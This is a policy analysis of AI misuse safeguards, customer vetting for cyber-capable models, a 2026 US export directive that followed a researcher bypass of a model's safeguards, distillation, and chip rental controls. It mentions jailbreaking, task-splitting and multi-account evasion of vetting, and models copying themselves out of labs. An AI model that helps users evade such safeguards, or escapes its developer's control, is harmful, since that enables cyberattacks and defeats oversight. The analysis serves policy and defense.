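If a company lowers its safeguards to match a laxer competitor's, the total risk of deliberate misuse stays the same only if attackers know about the competitor's model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using two models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. Suppose 100 people want help with an attack, and 60 of them know about the lax model and can use it. The other 40 stay with the careful company's well-known product, which blocks 95% of them, so two get help. If the company lowers its safeguards to the competitor's level and blocks only half, 20 get help. The extra 18 are people who were not using the competitor's model, even though it was available.

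Attackers often can't easily switch to a competitor's less protected model when it is open-weight, because running a very large model takes expensive machines or some skill with rented ones. A careful company's safeguards therefore still protect against less capable attackers for some time after a comparable open-weight model appears.

The justification is weaker for accidents, which grow with the number of users. Suppose six companies have ten million users each. Five are careful, and their models give seriously harmful medical advice to one user in 100,000 each year. The sixth is careless, and its model does so to one user in 10,000. Each year, the careful companies' models harm 500 people in total and the careless company's model harms 1,000. If all five adopt the careless standard, the total rises from 1,500 to 6,000. Each company that relaxes its standard harms 900 more people, whatever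 its competitors do, because each company has different users.

Loss of control over a model is similar, and possibly worse. Williams and colleagues note that each additional risky model adds to the danger, and that several escaped models might exchange code or reinforce one another's harmful behavior. Google's policy is partly consistent with this argument, since it leaves competitors out when it judges safeguards for such models. But it may still consider them when it decides how well to secure the models' weights. Google acknowledges that this security also helps prevent a model from copying itself out of the laboratory, a risk that a competitor's weak security does not justify accepting.

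### Sudden and gradual erosion

Safety standards can fall quickly if one developer releases a capable model with poor safeguards and the others immediately weaken theirs to avoid losing customers. Williams and colleagues call this a race to the bottom, in which the least responsible company sets the standard for everyone. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the other developer limits how far its standards can fall, but that limit depends on the other developer's safeguards. A company that blocks 95% of harmful requests could drop to 51% and still keep the promise if its competitor blocks 50%.

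Small increases in risk are harder to notice. Suppose, using invented figures, that a lax developer's model creates a 2% chance of a serious attack in a year. Five other companies then relax their safeguards one after another, and each considers an increase "small" if it raises the existing risk by no more than a tenth.

| Company | Risk before its decision | Risk it adds | Risk afterward | Total increase so far |
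|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.00% | 0.20 points | 2.20% | 10% |
| B | 2.20% | 0.22 points | 2.42% | 21% |
| C | 2.42% | 0.24 points | 2.66% | 33% |
| D | 2.66% | 0.27 points | 2.93% | 46% |
| E | 2.93% | 0.29 points | 3.22% | 61% |

Every company follows its own rule, yet together they raise the risk by 61%. If each takes a second such step, the risk reaches 5.2%. After *n* steps that each raise the risk by a share *s* of its current level, a starting risk R₀ becomes R₀(1 + *s*)ⁿ. Measuring every step against the original 2% would help only a little, because five steps of 0.2 percentage points still bring the risk to 3%. A joint limit of 0.2 points for all five would hold it at 2.2%, but someone would have to divide the allowance among competitors.

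The result also depends on what "small" means. If it meant a fiftieth instead of a tenth, the five decisions together would add only about 10%. OpenAI's clause uses "meaningfully" and Anthropic's earlier clause used "small", but neither company gave a number.

Other industries use marginal risk differently. Under a principle in European transport regulation, a new system must be at least as safe as the best existing one. Williams and colleagues doubt that an airline could persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules on the grounds that a competitor had killed more passengers. Biosecurity is closer to the AI companies' reasoning, since one more laboratory working on a widely studied virus may add relatively little risk. However, those laboratories work under strict outside supervision.

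Courts may discourage companies from relaxing their safety rules in response to competitors. A company that recognizes a danger, guards against it and later weakens its safeguards can hardly claim that the harm was unforeseeable. Williams and colleagues compare this to the case of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. No single mine could have prevented the disease by taking precautions, but some courts would hold them all liable.

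Anthropic's latest decision was more cautious than its policy required. On November 30 it paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) describes the pause as a delay of at least six weeks to the main training of Anthropic's next flagship model, while smaller research continued. Amodei said no safety incident had caused the pause.

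Amodei does not expect voluntary restraint to be enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for American legislation, and UA.News quotes him as saying that law is "the only way to ensure widespread compliance". The proposals include independent testing, risk assessments before each new training run, and a regulator able to block a dangerous release. Such a federal law would stop American companies from using one another's weak safeguards as an excuse. It would not by itself bind Z.ai or Moonshot, so American companies could still cite those firms' published models as a reason to relax their own safeguards, unless the law also set a minimum standard that applied regardless of what competitors did.

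## Controls on customers and on buyers of AI companies

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can choose who uses it, whatever its competitors publish. Anthropic and OpenAI both vet users before giving them access to the models that are best at attacking and defending computer systems. Governments can also tell a developer which customers it may serve, or block the sale of the developer itself.

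### How a developer vets its customers

Through its Cyber Verification Program, Anthropic vets organizations that want to use Claude for security work that its safeguards would otherwise block. An organization applies once, and its administrators then assign places to staff. According to Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude*, applicants give details of the organization and the person applying, describe their security work, and attest that they have the security controls required for the access they want. The attestation matters because a thief who cannot break into Anthropic may be able to break into a customer and use the model from there.

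A customer can give a genuine name and address and still be controlled by someone else. A subsidiary can have its own registration, office and bank account while a foreign parent decides what it does with the model. To keep out the parent, a developer has to trace who owns the subsidiary, and the owner may change later.

A customer's purpose is harder to check because attackers and defenders do much of the same work. Someone testing a bank's defenses with the bank's permission sends a model much the same requests as someone planning to rob it. The developer can ask applicants what they intend to do and later compare their answers with the requests they send.

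The developer then decides how much access to give. Anthropic's program has gone from one tier to three, according to the company's *Real time cyber safeguards*. Organizations that use its API or its Enterprise plan can apply for any tier, while independent researchers can get only Defense Access. Nobody needs the program for everyday tasks such as reviewing code or fixing known flaws.

The most restricted model is not always far ahead of the next one. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic tested its models on 1,829 vulnerabilities that others had published. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them, and Opus 5.5 found 81.3% with its safeguards off. But an unnamed security firm told Anthropic that every other leading model it tried had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found.

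After admitting a customer, the developer monitors use. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, suggests looking for logins from unexpected places and suspicious patterns of requests, especially from customers with reduced safeguards. It adds that detailed monitoring may be inappropriate when customers handle classified information, so the developer has to rely more on its initial checks in those cases. If a customer misuses the model, the developer can close the account, but the customer keeps any information already obtained, such as details of a previously unknown flaw in a widely used program.

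| Step | What it should establish | How a determined customer may get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Who is applying | Stolen or borrowed credentials |
| Ownership | Who controls the applicant | A new subsidiary or a front company |
| Purpose | What the applicant wants the model for | A false description |
| Tier | Which tasks the model will perform | Splitting a forbidden task into harmless-looking steps |
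| Monitoring | Whether use matches the stated purpose | Spreading requests across several accounts |
| Withdrawal | An end to further use | Keeping earlier answers and applying under another name |

### Who gets in

In April 2026 Anthropic gave roughly 50 partners access to Mythos Preview, and on June 2 it announced about 150 more in over 15 countries. The new group included organizations in power, water and healthcare, and many that maintain software others depend on. Anthropic estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. New partners had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

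Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organizations and researchers to need the most advanced cyber tools. Even if the total is only 200,000, the program's 200 organizations were one in a thousand. Anthropic also predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 about two months later, so for browser attacks the defenders' head start was shorter than Anthropic had expected.

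Anthropic has since widened access through its verification programs. On November 30, Mythos 5.2 became available to verified US public-sector security teams through AWS GovCloud, Amazon's cloud service for government work, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026).

Outsiders can learn little about these decisions, as a recent case shows. Data Ingenious, an Indian email and software company, announced on November 21 that it had gained access to Mythos 5.2. The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2 cybersecurity* (2026) notes that the company did not disclose which employees have access or its tier, which determines the uses Anthropic allows. Its chief executive wrote that Mythos 5.2 security was "now delivered to our customers." This may mean only that the company scans its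 own products for flaws, in which case its customers do not use the model. If customers could send requests to the model, Anthropic would need to know about them too.

OpenAI also restricts its strongest cyber capabilities to vetted users, through its Daybreak program. By June it had two tiers of access and was vetting security researchers and organizations, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). The US government asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). OpenAI also reportedly gave the government approval rights over certain customers, according to the National Law Review.

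*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defense research institute RUSI, accepts that there are good reasons for tiers of access but asks who sets them, by what published criteria, and what a rejected applicant can do. Some security researchers do not understand what kind of access they have received. RUSI contrasts the American approach with the EU's AI Act, which gives regulators published legal powers to examine models. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, set up voluntary early access for the US government, but the threshold for which models it covers is classified.

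### The directive of June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Fable was the public model with safeguards and Mythos was the restricted one, as with the later 5.2 versions. Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The letter required a license before any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could use either model. It gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

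Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. A filter based on location would have let through a Canadian visiting Texas and blocked an American living in Toronto. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, reported that early testers such as Cisco and the security company Dragos kept access to the older Mythos Preview, while the EU's cybersecurity agency lost it.

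Anthropic complied but argued that the bypass was too minor to justify recalling a product. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities in the company's later tests, and that every model tested, including Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, reproduced the demonstration of how to exploit one. If those results are right, this bypass gave foreign users nothing they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the tests.

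The government may have had a broader concern. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. He told a House committee in July that the letter was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model," according to S&P Global (2026). He confirmed that no other departments had formally reviewed the decision, and said the law did not require them to. The committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, complained that private letters to individual companies were replacing transparent rules that apply to everyone.

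On June 26 a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. Around 100 organizations regained access, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The letter did not mention Fable, the version with more safeguards, so nobody could use Fable for the next few days.

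The department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flagged more harmless programming requests. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity. He added that the department could reimpose the restrictions, DW reported.

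The episode also led Anthropic to begin work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. The draft has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools,
- how many kinds of attack it helps with,
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack,
- how easily someone can find it.

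The first criterion measures marginal risk, and the Amazon technique would score low on it, based on Anthropic's tests. A government using such a scale could still restrict a model for other reasons, but it would have to say what the model adds to what is already available.

Foreigners can now use the successors of both models, with Fable open to the public and Mythos to verified organizations. The executive order still lets companies choose whether to give the government early access, for up to 30 days before release. But Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not cooperate.

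The shutdown gave foreign customers a reason to look for other suppliers. In mid-June, while Fable was offline, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a model anyone could download. At the G7 summit that month, President Macron of France warned that an American off switch would harm both the economies that build on American AI and the companies that sell it. Chinese models handled about 61% of the tokens routed through OpenRouter in mid-2026, according to the National Law Review, but that share had grown over many months, so the directive cannot explain most of it.

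### Whether hosted access is an export

The directive assumed that the models were controlled technology and that letting a foreigner use them counted as an export. Under American rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But a Fable user gets answers to questions without receiving the model's weights, which are the technology itself.

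Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release. In 2016 BIS explained that potential access to a technology is not a release if it does not reveal the technology. BIS had also classified cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. It also notes that Congress is considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote access. The bill would hardly be needed if BIS already had that authority.

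The government could argue that access amounts to release, because distillation turns a model's answers into a copy of its abilities. The Harvard essay counters this argument with the example of object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The rules exclude object code from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct human-readable source code from it. The comparison is imperfect, because the alleged campaigns against Claude collected millions of answers. But even those campaigns would more easily justify controls on bulk collection by particular customers than a ban on all foreign users.

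Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, suggested that a model's individual answers might count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to develop a controlled item. Users clearly receive the answers, so this theory avoids the argument about release. However, the letter restricted the models themselves and did not identify any such items.

The order's breadth was a separate problem. One of the two provisions that Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, but the order covered foreigners of every nationality. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported ability to attack computer systems gave Commerce some factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but the firm found no precedent for extending that concern to every country.

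Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the directive. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the court may never decide the question. Critics have the stronger argument under the existing rules, at least for ordinary use. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent by Blocking* explains that export law developed around separate transfers from one party to another. A hosted model is instead a service anyone can use at any time.

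The law on weights is clearer. A January 2025 rule requires licenses to export the weights of advanced closed models, and it was still in the regulations as of July 2026. The Harvard essay says the Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, but the National Law Review found that the administration had only issued a press release and stopped enforcing it. Commerce could start enforcing it again without writing a new rule, but doing so would not settle whether hosted access is an export.

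### Sales to subsidiaries in Singapore

Customer checks based on a company's location can miss who owns it. The Atlantic Council, a research institute in Washington, cites a Financial Times report from the summer of 2026 that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parents are on the Pentagon's 1260H list of firms with likely ties to the Chinese military. The list restricts Defense Department purchases, and export law did not restrict the subsidiaries' use of AI, so American companies could legally sell to them.

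Google said it allows services in Singapore and Hong Kong under terms that forbid distillation. OpenAI said it serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it can enforce its protections, but restricts access in mainland China and Hong Kong. Anthropic's rules are stricter and also exclude Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. A subsidiary that Anthropic turns away may therefore still be able to buy a comparable model from a competitor.

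The Atlantic Council compares these sales with the trade in spyware, software that secretly monitors someone's phone or computer. In 2013 dozens of countries added spyware to the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement to restrict exports of weapons and of technology with military uses. Some countries never joined, and others enforced it loosely. The Council's study of the market from 1992 to 2024 found that spyware companies set up subsidiaries abroad to escape controls at home. The Israeli company QuaDream used one to reach European customers when it faced export restrictions.

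In both the spyware and AI markets, companies can change their structure faster than governments update their lists. As of July 2026, BIS had added no names to its export blacklist since October 2025, its longest gap since 2008, according to S&P Global. But spyware sellers moved abroad to escape the rules, whereas in AI the buyers set up elsewhere. OpenAI and Google remain subject to American law, so a requirement that they check who owns their customers should be easier to enforce than a rule on spyware companies that can relocate.

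The Atlantic Council recommends such checks along the whole chain of resellers and business customers. It also wants authorities to track owners and executives, who often reappear under a new company name. Allies would have to adopt similar rules, since Chinese laboratories could otherwise use subsidiaries in countries without such rules.

### Legal responses to distillation

Developers' quickest response to distillation is to suspend accounts. OpenAI suspended users affiliated with Alibaba in June 2026 over suspected distillation, according to the Atlantic Council. A suspension needs no court order, but it only helps until the operator opens new accounts. Companies can also sue, as Microsoft did in December 2024 against a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI models, which customers used to make sexual images of people without their consent. The named defendants were in Hong Kong,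 Vietnam, Iran and Britain, and CNAS cites the case as an example of how hard it is to enforce the law across borders.

Some of this conduct is probably already a crime in the United States. Using false credentials, for example, may count as wire fraud or unauthorized access to a computer. The proposed Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283, would direct the government to identify, punish and deter foreign groups that extract the abilities of American models. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously on April 22, 2026, which is an early step toward becoming law. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an investigation into Chinese theft of intellectual property, which could lead to sanctions.

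Companies could detect more campaigns if they shared information, since each may see only part of a distiller's traffic. CNAS proposes a shared database of hashes, short codes computed from suspicious signals. Matching codes would show that two companies had seen the same activity, without either disclosing customers' prompts. Companies hesitate to share information partly because antitrust law limits cooperation between competitors and the Stored Communications Act limits what they may disclose about customers. CNAS wants the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to clarify what is allowed.

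CNAS also recommends adding the resellers to the export blacklist, but doubts that this would force American companies to stop serving them. On June 2 it wrote that BIS did not think its rules controlled hosted use of a model. The directive to Anthropic ten days later was based on the opposite interpretation. To avoid relying on those rules, CNAS proposes an emergency order under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which would let the government forbid American companies to provide AI services to named foreign firms. If distillation continued, the government could freeze those firms' assets and extend the sanctions to their subsidiaries.

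Such sanctions would deal with ownership directly, since they also cover any company at least half owned by sanctioned firms. But they may have their own legal weakness, because the emergency powers act forbids controls on "informational materials" and, according to the Harvard essay, a model's answers arguably qualify. The customer suing over the June directive has already made that argument. Even if the courts rejected it, a reseller could still use stolen accounts, so the sanctions would work best against large companies with assets and customers to lose.

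### Takeovers and investment review

A trusted customer can also come under new ownership. SpaceX, which owns an AI developer that competes with OpenAI, bought Cursor, the maker of an AI programming tool. OpenAI then announced a plan to end Cursor's access to its models. Ending access keeps the new owner from using the models through the company it bought, but does not affect the staff, code and business records it acquired.

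Governments can stop some takeovers. In the United States, the Committee on Foreign Investment reviews foreign purchases of American companies, and the president can block them. This review does not cover SpaceX's purchase of Cursor, because SpaceX is American. Other governments have similar powers. China blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, a maker of AI agents, even though Manus had moved its headquarters from China to Singapore.

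Investment review works best against a buyer that needs a whole organization, because blocking the purchase forces it to assemble the model, the staff and the computing power separately. Timing matters a great deal, because if a government orders a buyer to sell the company a year after the purchase, the buyer may keep the know-how and copies of the weights.

A blocked buyer can still hire the company's engineers one at a time, pay for its hosted models or download a published one. Review also depends on knowing who the real investor is. The Atlantic Council found that cross-border funding in the spyware industry makes owners hard to trace. It wants the US Treasury's rules on American investment abroad, which focus mainly on semiconductors, to cover offensive AI capabilities explicitly. Those rules could deny a foreign developer American money but could not stop it from raising money at home.

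### Cato's objections to customer checks

In November 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization, argued against broad legal requirements to check AI companies' customers. It accepts checks when a laboratory gives a few partners early access to its most capable systems, so its objections apply more to a general mandate than to a program like Project Glasswing.

Cato worries that "cyber-related activity" has no clear limits. Testing a network, studying a vulnerability and installing routine fixes could all qualify, and a laboratory that faces penalties for missing a criminal would report every borderline case. To see how quickly false alarms grow, suppose a check flags 90% of malicious customers and 2% of honest ones, and that malicious customers are more common among applicants for a dangerous capability than among customers in general.

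| | Applicants for a restricted cyber model | All customers of a popular service |
|---|---|---|
| People checked | 10,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Malicious | 100 | 1,000 |
| Malicious people flagged | 90 | 900 |
| Honest people flagged | 198 | 199,980 |
| Share of flagged people who are malicious | 31% | 0.4% |

Staff could investigate 288 flagged applicants thoroughly, but they could hardly do the same for 200,000 customers. The example supports strict checks on a small group and light ones on everyone else, which is roughly how Anthropic treats Mythos and Fable. The drawback of light checks is that the public model's safeguards then have to block some honest work. This problem has been shrinking. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and Anthropic says the newer version's safeguards are just as robust.

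Cato's evidence comes from banking. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 and identify the person making them. Cato says that in one year the reporting regime cost $59 billion and produced 28 million reports but only 275 investigations by the tax authority, or about one for every 102,000 reports. These figures are a serious reason for caution about mass reporting, but they understate its benefits because they leave out investigations by other agencies and crimes that the rules deterred. An AI developer can also do more than report, since it can refuse a dangerous request before anyone opens an investigation.

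Cato would first try heavier penalties for computer crime, better-funded enforcement and stronger security practices. These could all help regardless of which model a criminal uses. But penalties do little against a foreign intelligence service or a gang in a country that will not arrest its members, and Cato itself doubts that American subpoenas have much effect abroad.

The privacy objection is stronger. To get access, a company may have to describe its products or its clients' unrepaired flaws. A thief who stole such records from thousands of customers would learn which systems are weak and who is testing them, and the records would exist only because the law required them. Cato also expects some researchers and journalists to stop asking legitimate questions if they know that the government may read them. Developers can reduce the danger by collecting less data and deleting it sooner.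 When Anthropic launched Fable, it made keeping customers' data for 30 days mandatory, which it said was costly but necessary for studying jailbreaks. Banks must keep their records for five years. A mandate with a short retention limit would be less dangerous than one modeled on banking, but a thief could still do a lot of damage with 30 days of records.

Cato also expects criminals to lie, so checks "filter for candor, more so than criminality." It imagines a tester working for a rural hospital and a ransomware gang member entering the same request to map a network, and observes that the developer cannot tell them apart without knowing more about them. That example also supports checking identity, because the hospital can confirm that it hired the tester, whereas the gang member has to forge a confirmation or steal an account. Some criminals will succeed, as the resellers of Claude accounts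 have shown. Others will spread their work across several providers or run an open-weight model on their own hardware, which Cato considers cheaper and harder to detect than splitting up bank deposits.

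## Controls on chips and rented computing power

A criminal who runs an open-weight model privately avoids every customer check but still needs hardware to run it. Governments can control chips more easily than weights, because anyone can copy weights and send them across a border unnoticed, while each chip has to travel from a factory to a data center. Few companies make advanced chips, so a government can regulate most of the supply through a handful of sellers. Nvidia alone had a 90% share of China's AI computing before American export controls, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Training a leading model also takes thousands of chips, usually at large sites that are hard to hide. Governments lose most of these advantages with small users, since a single server can fit in any office.

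The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. A year later it extended the restriction to chips bought for companies headquartered in China, even if they were shipped elsewhere. In January 2026 it partly relaxed the policy and began to consider, case by case, sales to China of chips no more powerful than Nvidia's H200. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that this could allow up to one million chips into China.

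### Renting chips abroad

A company that cannot import chips can rent them abroad, as Chinese laboratories have done in Southeast Asia, and take home only the trained model's weights. BIS, the export control agency, had long treated such rentals as a service outside its rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls such remote access "a path of least resistance" for restricted buyers.

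Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand have become regular top-ten importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the computing power available to China at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used data-center chip. Most of that total comes from domestic companies and from machines that Chinese users access through the cloud.

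### The rule of November 19, 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of this gap with an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to supply advanced chips to a foreign data center if the supplier knows that the center gives, or will give, "significant" computing power to certain companies. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). The companies covered are those with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in more than 20 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

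The parent-company test covers the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, which OpenAI and Google could legally serve. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule also applies when a customer from an unrestricted country trains models for a restricted company or provides models to one.

An operator cannot stay under the threshold by splitting a large customer's computing among several buildings. BIS adds up the capacity of data centers that share resources and workloads as a single whole, even if only a digital connection joins them. If a data center starts serving restricted companies above the threshold after the chips are sold, its operator needs a license, whether or not the operator imported the chips. Operators of centers that were already doing so before November 19 have 90 days, until February 17, 2027,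 to get one.

Chip sellers must now obtain details of how a data center checks its own customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data center refuses or cannot answer, BIS presumes the seller knows of a forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt before going ahead. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes any company under Chinese ownership or control as covered. BIS's own summary is narrower and ties the license requirement to a company's headquarters and ultimate parent. A Chinese investor's 30% stake in a Dubai company should therefore prompt questions but would not by itself require a license.

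A separate license requirement covers all advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. BIS chose these countries because it sees a high risk that chips sent there will reach forbidden users. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports the shipments to BIS every month. The exemption does not extend to the rule on rentals (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). An American cloud company can therefore bring chips into Malaysia without this license, but still needs permission to rent 1,000 H100s there to Alibaba.

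BIS will consider license applications for rentals case by case, so they are not banned outright. Data centers that only run recommendation systems for shops or social media are exempt. According to National Law Review, the rule also leaves out data centers inside the United States, because a chip installed there has not been exported. A Chinese company might therefore be able to rent computing power in Texas without the license it would need in Malaysia. The Remote Access Security Act could close that gap. The House of Representatives passed it on January 12, 2026, but it has not become law.

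BIS had asked Congress for authority over remote access, but Congress has not passed such a law, and WilmerHale questions whether BIS can legally impose every part of the rule without it. BIS also claims that its 2023 rule already required a license whenever a restricted company used more than half of a data center's computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's assertions about past rentals "contestable". A court that rejected the controls on rentals might still uphold the five-country requirement, which concerns physical shipments.

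The rule repealed most of the January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, including its unenforced license requirement for exporting the weights of advanced closed models. Commerce can therefore no longer simply start enforcing that requirement.

### What the threshold allows

BIS calculates a chip's total processing performance from the maker's claims about its speed:

TPP = 2 × M × b

Here M is the peak number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions, and b is the number of bits in each value. A multiply-accumulate step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, so it counts as two operations. An H100 can do about 495 trillion such steps a second with 16-bit values, which gives it a TPP of 15,832. It takes 758 H100s to exceed the threshold, or 223 of Nvidia's newer B300s, which each have a TPP of 54,000.

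For 750 H100s, just under the threshold, the peak speed is 750 × 990 trillion, or about 7.4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume that the developer gets 40% of the peak. There are about 7.8 million seconds in 90 days, and the total is then

7.4 × 10¹⁷ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Epoch AI estimates about 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, nearly nine times as much. The table shows how long the same 750 chips would need for several jobs. The figures for finished models are Epoch AI's estimates, and the one for GPT-5 is speculative. The first row is an invented example that uses the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each token of training text.

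| Job | Operations | Time on 750 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model that uses 50 billion parameters per token on 10 billion tokens | 3 × 10²¹ | Under 3 hours |
| Training Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | About 7½ months |
| Training GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | About 2 years |
| Training GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | About 7 years |

A company that stays under the threshold therefore cannot train a leading model from scratch in any useful time, but it could train something like Kimi K2.5 in well under a year. The rule limits how much computing power a data center provides at once, not how long a customer uses it, so a developer can accumulate a lot of computing over time without a license. Training with 8-bit values would roughly halve the times, because an H100 can process twice as many of them per second as 16-bit values.

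Adapting an existing model is far easier than training a new one. A developer with published weights and purchased answers could fine-tune a model in an afternoon, although reinforcement learning would take much longer. The threshold also leaves room to run finished models. Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked chips for Kimi K3, and 11 such installations with H100s, or three with B300s, would fit under the threshold. BIS says it wants to prevent the "training or running" of advanced models on restricted computing power, but a threshold this high can only limit running them on a large scale and will hardly affect a ransomware gang that wants to run one copy of a downloaded model.

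Renting from several unconnected operators might let a developer use even more chips without reaching the threshold. Ten data centers with 700 H100s each would all be below it if nothing linked them. Training one model on all ten would require connecting them, which should bring them under the rule, but separate copies of a finished model can run in each data center without that connection.

The threshold is still stricter than that of the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have let a customer buy 26,900,000 TPP a year without a license, more than twice as much. A lower threshold would catch more training runs but cover many more ordinary customers. It would also be harder to enforce, because small sites are less conspicuous. The 95 servers that hold 758 H100s draw about one megawatt, whereas BIS, in guidance from May 2025, told exporters to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts.

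### Smuggled chips and the Megaspeed case

Rental controls achieve less if the chips themselves reach China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total compute and roughly 870 times the rental threshold. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, which directly supports the low end of the range. The higher estimates rely on inferences about undetected smuggling.

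Other evidence also suggests smuggling on a large scale. In September 2026 Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* compared customs records for 2024 and 2025, in which China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Countries' trade figures often differ for innocent reasons, such as different treatment of goods in transit, but a sixfold gap is hard to explain that way. CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, identified three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users, including direct purchases by universities. American prosecutors have charged 17 people in six smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, according to Outlook India's *Megaspeed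 Was Investigated By US Agencies In 2024*.

The most prominent current case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips and rents out their computing power across Southeast Asia. US authorities have been investigating since 2024 whether it passed chips on to Chinese companies. A sister company in Malaysia bought at least $4.8 billion of equipment containing Nvidia technology between June 2024 and February 2026, according to trade records cited in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia business partner Megaspeed denies ‘illegal transfer of AI chips’ to China* (2026). Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. US officials also suspect a former Megaspeed executive of working for Chinese intelligence, an allegation Beijing calls a "groundless" smear.

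Megaspeed denies any illegal transfer and says inspections by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia found no violation. Nvidia said in December 2025 that its own review had found no diversion. The Commerce and Justice departments say Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, but it may have done so as a precaution, which would be consistent with its review. In a joint statement reported by Outlook India, the departments promised action against any criminal conduct that "may have occurred", so the allegation of smuggling remains unproven.

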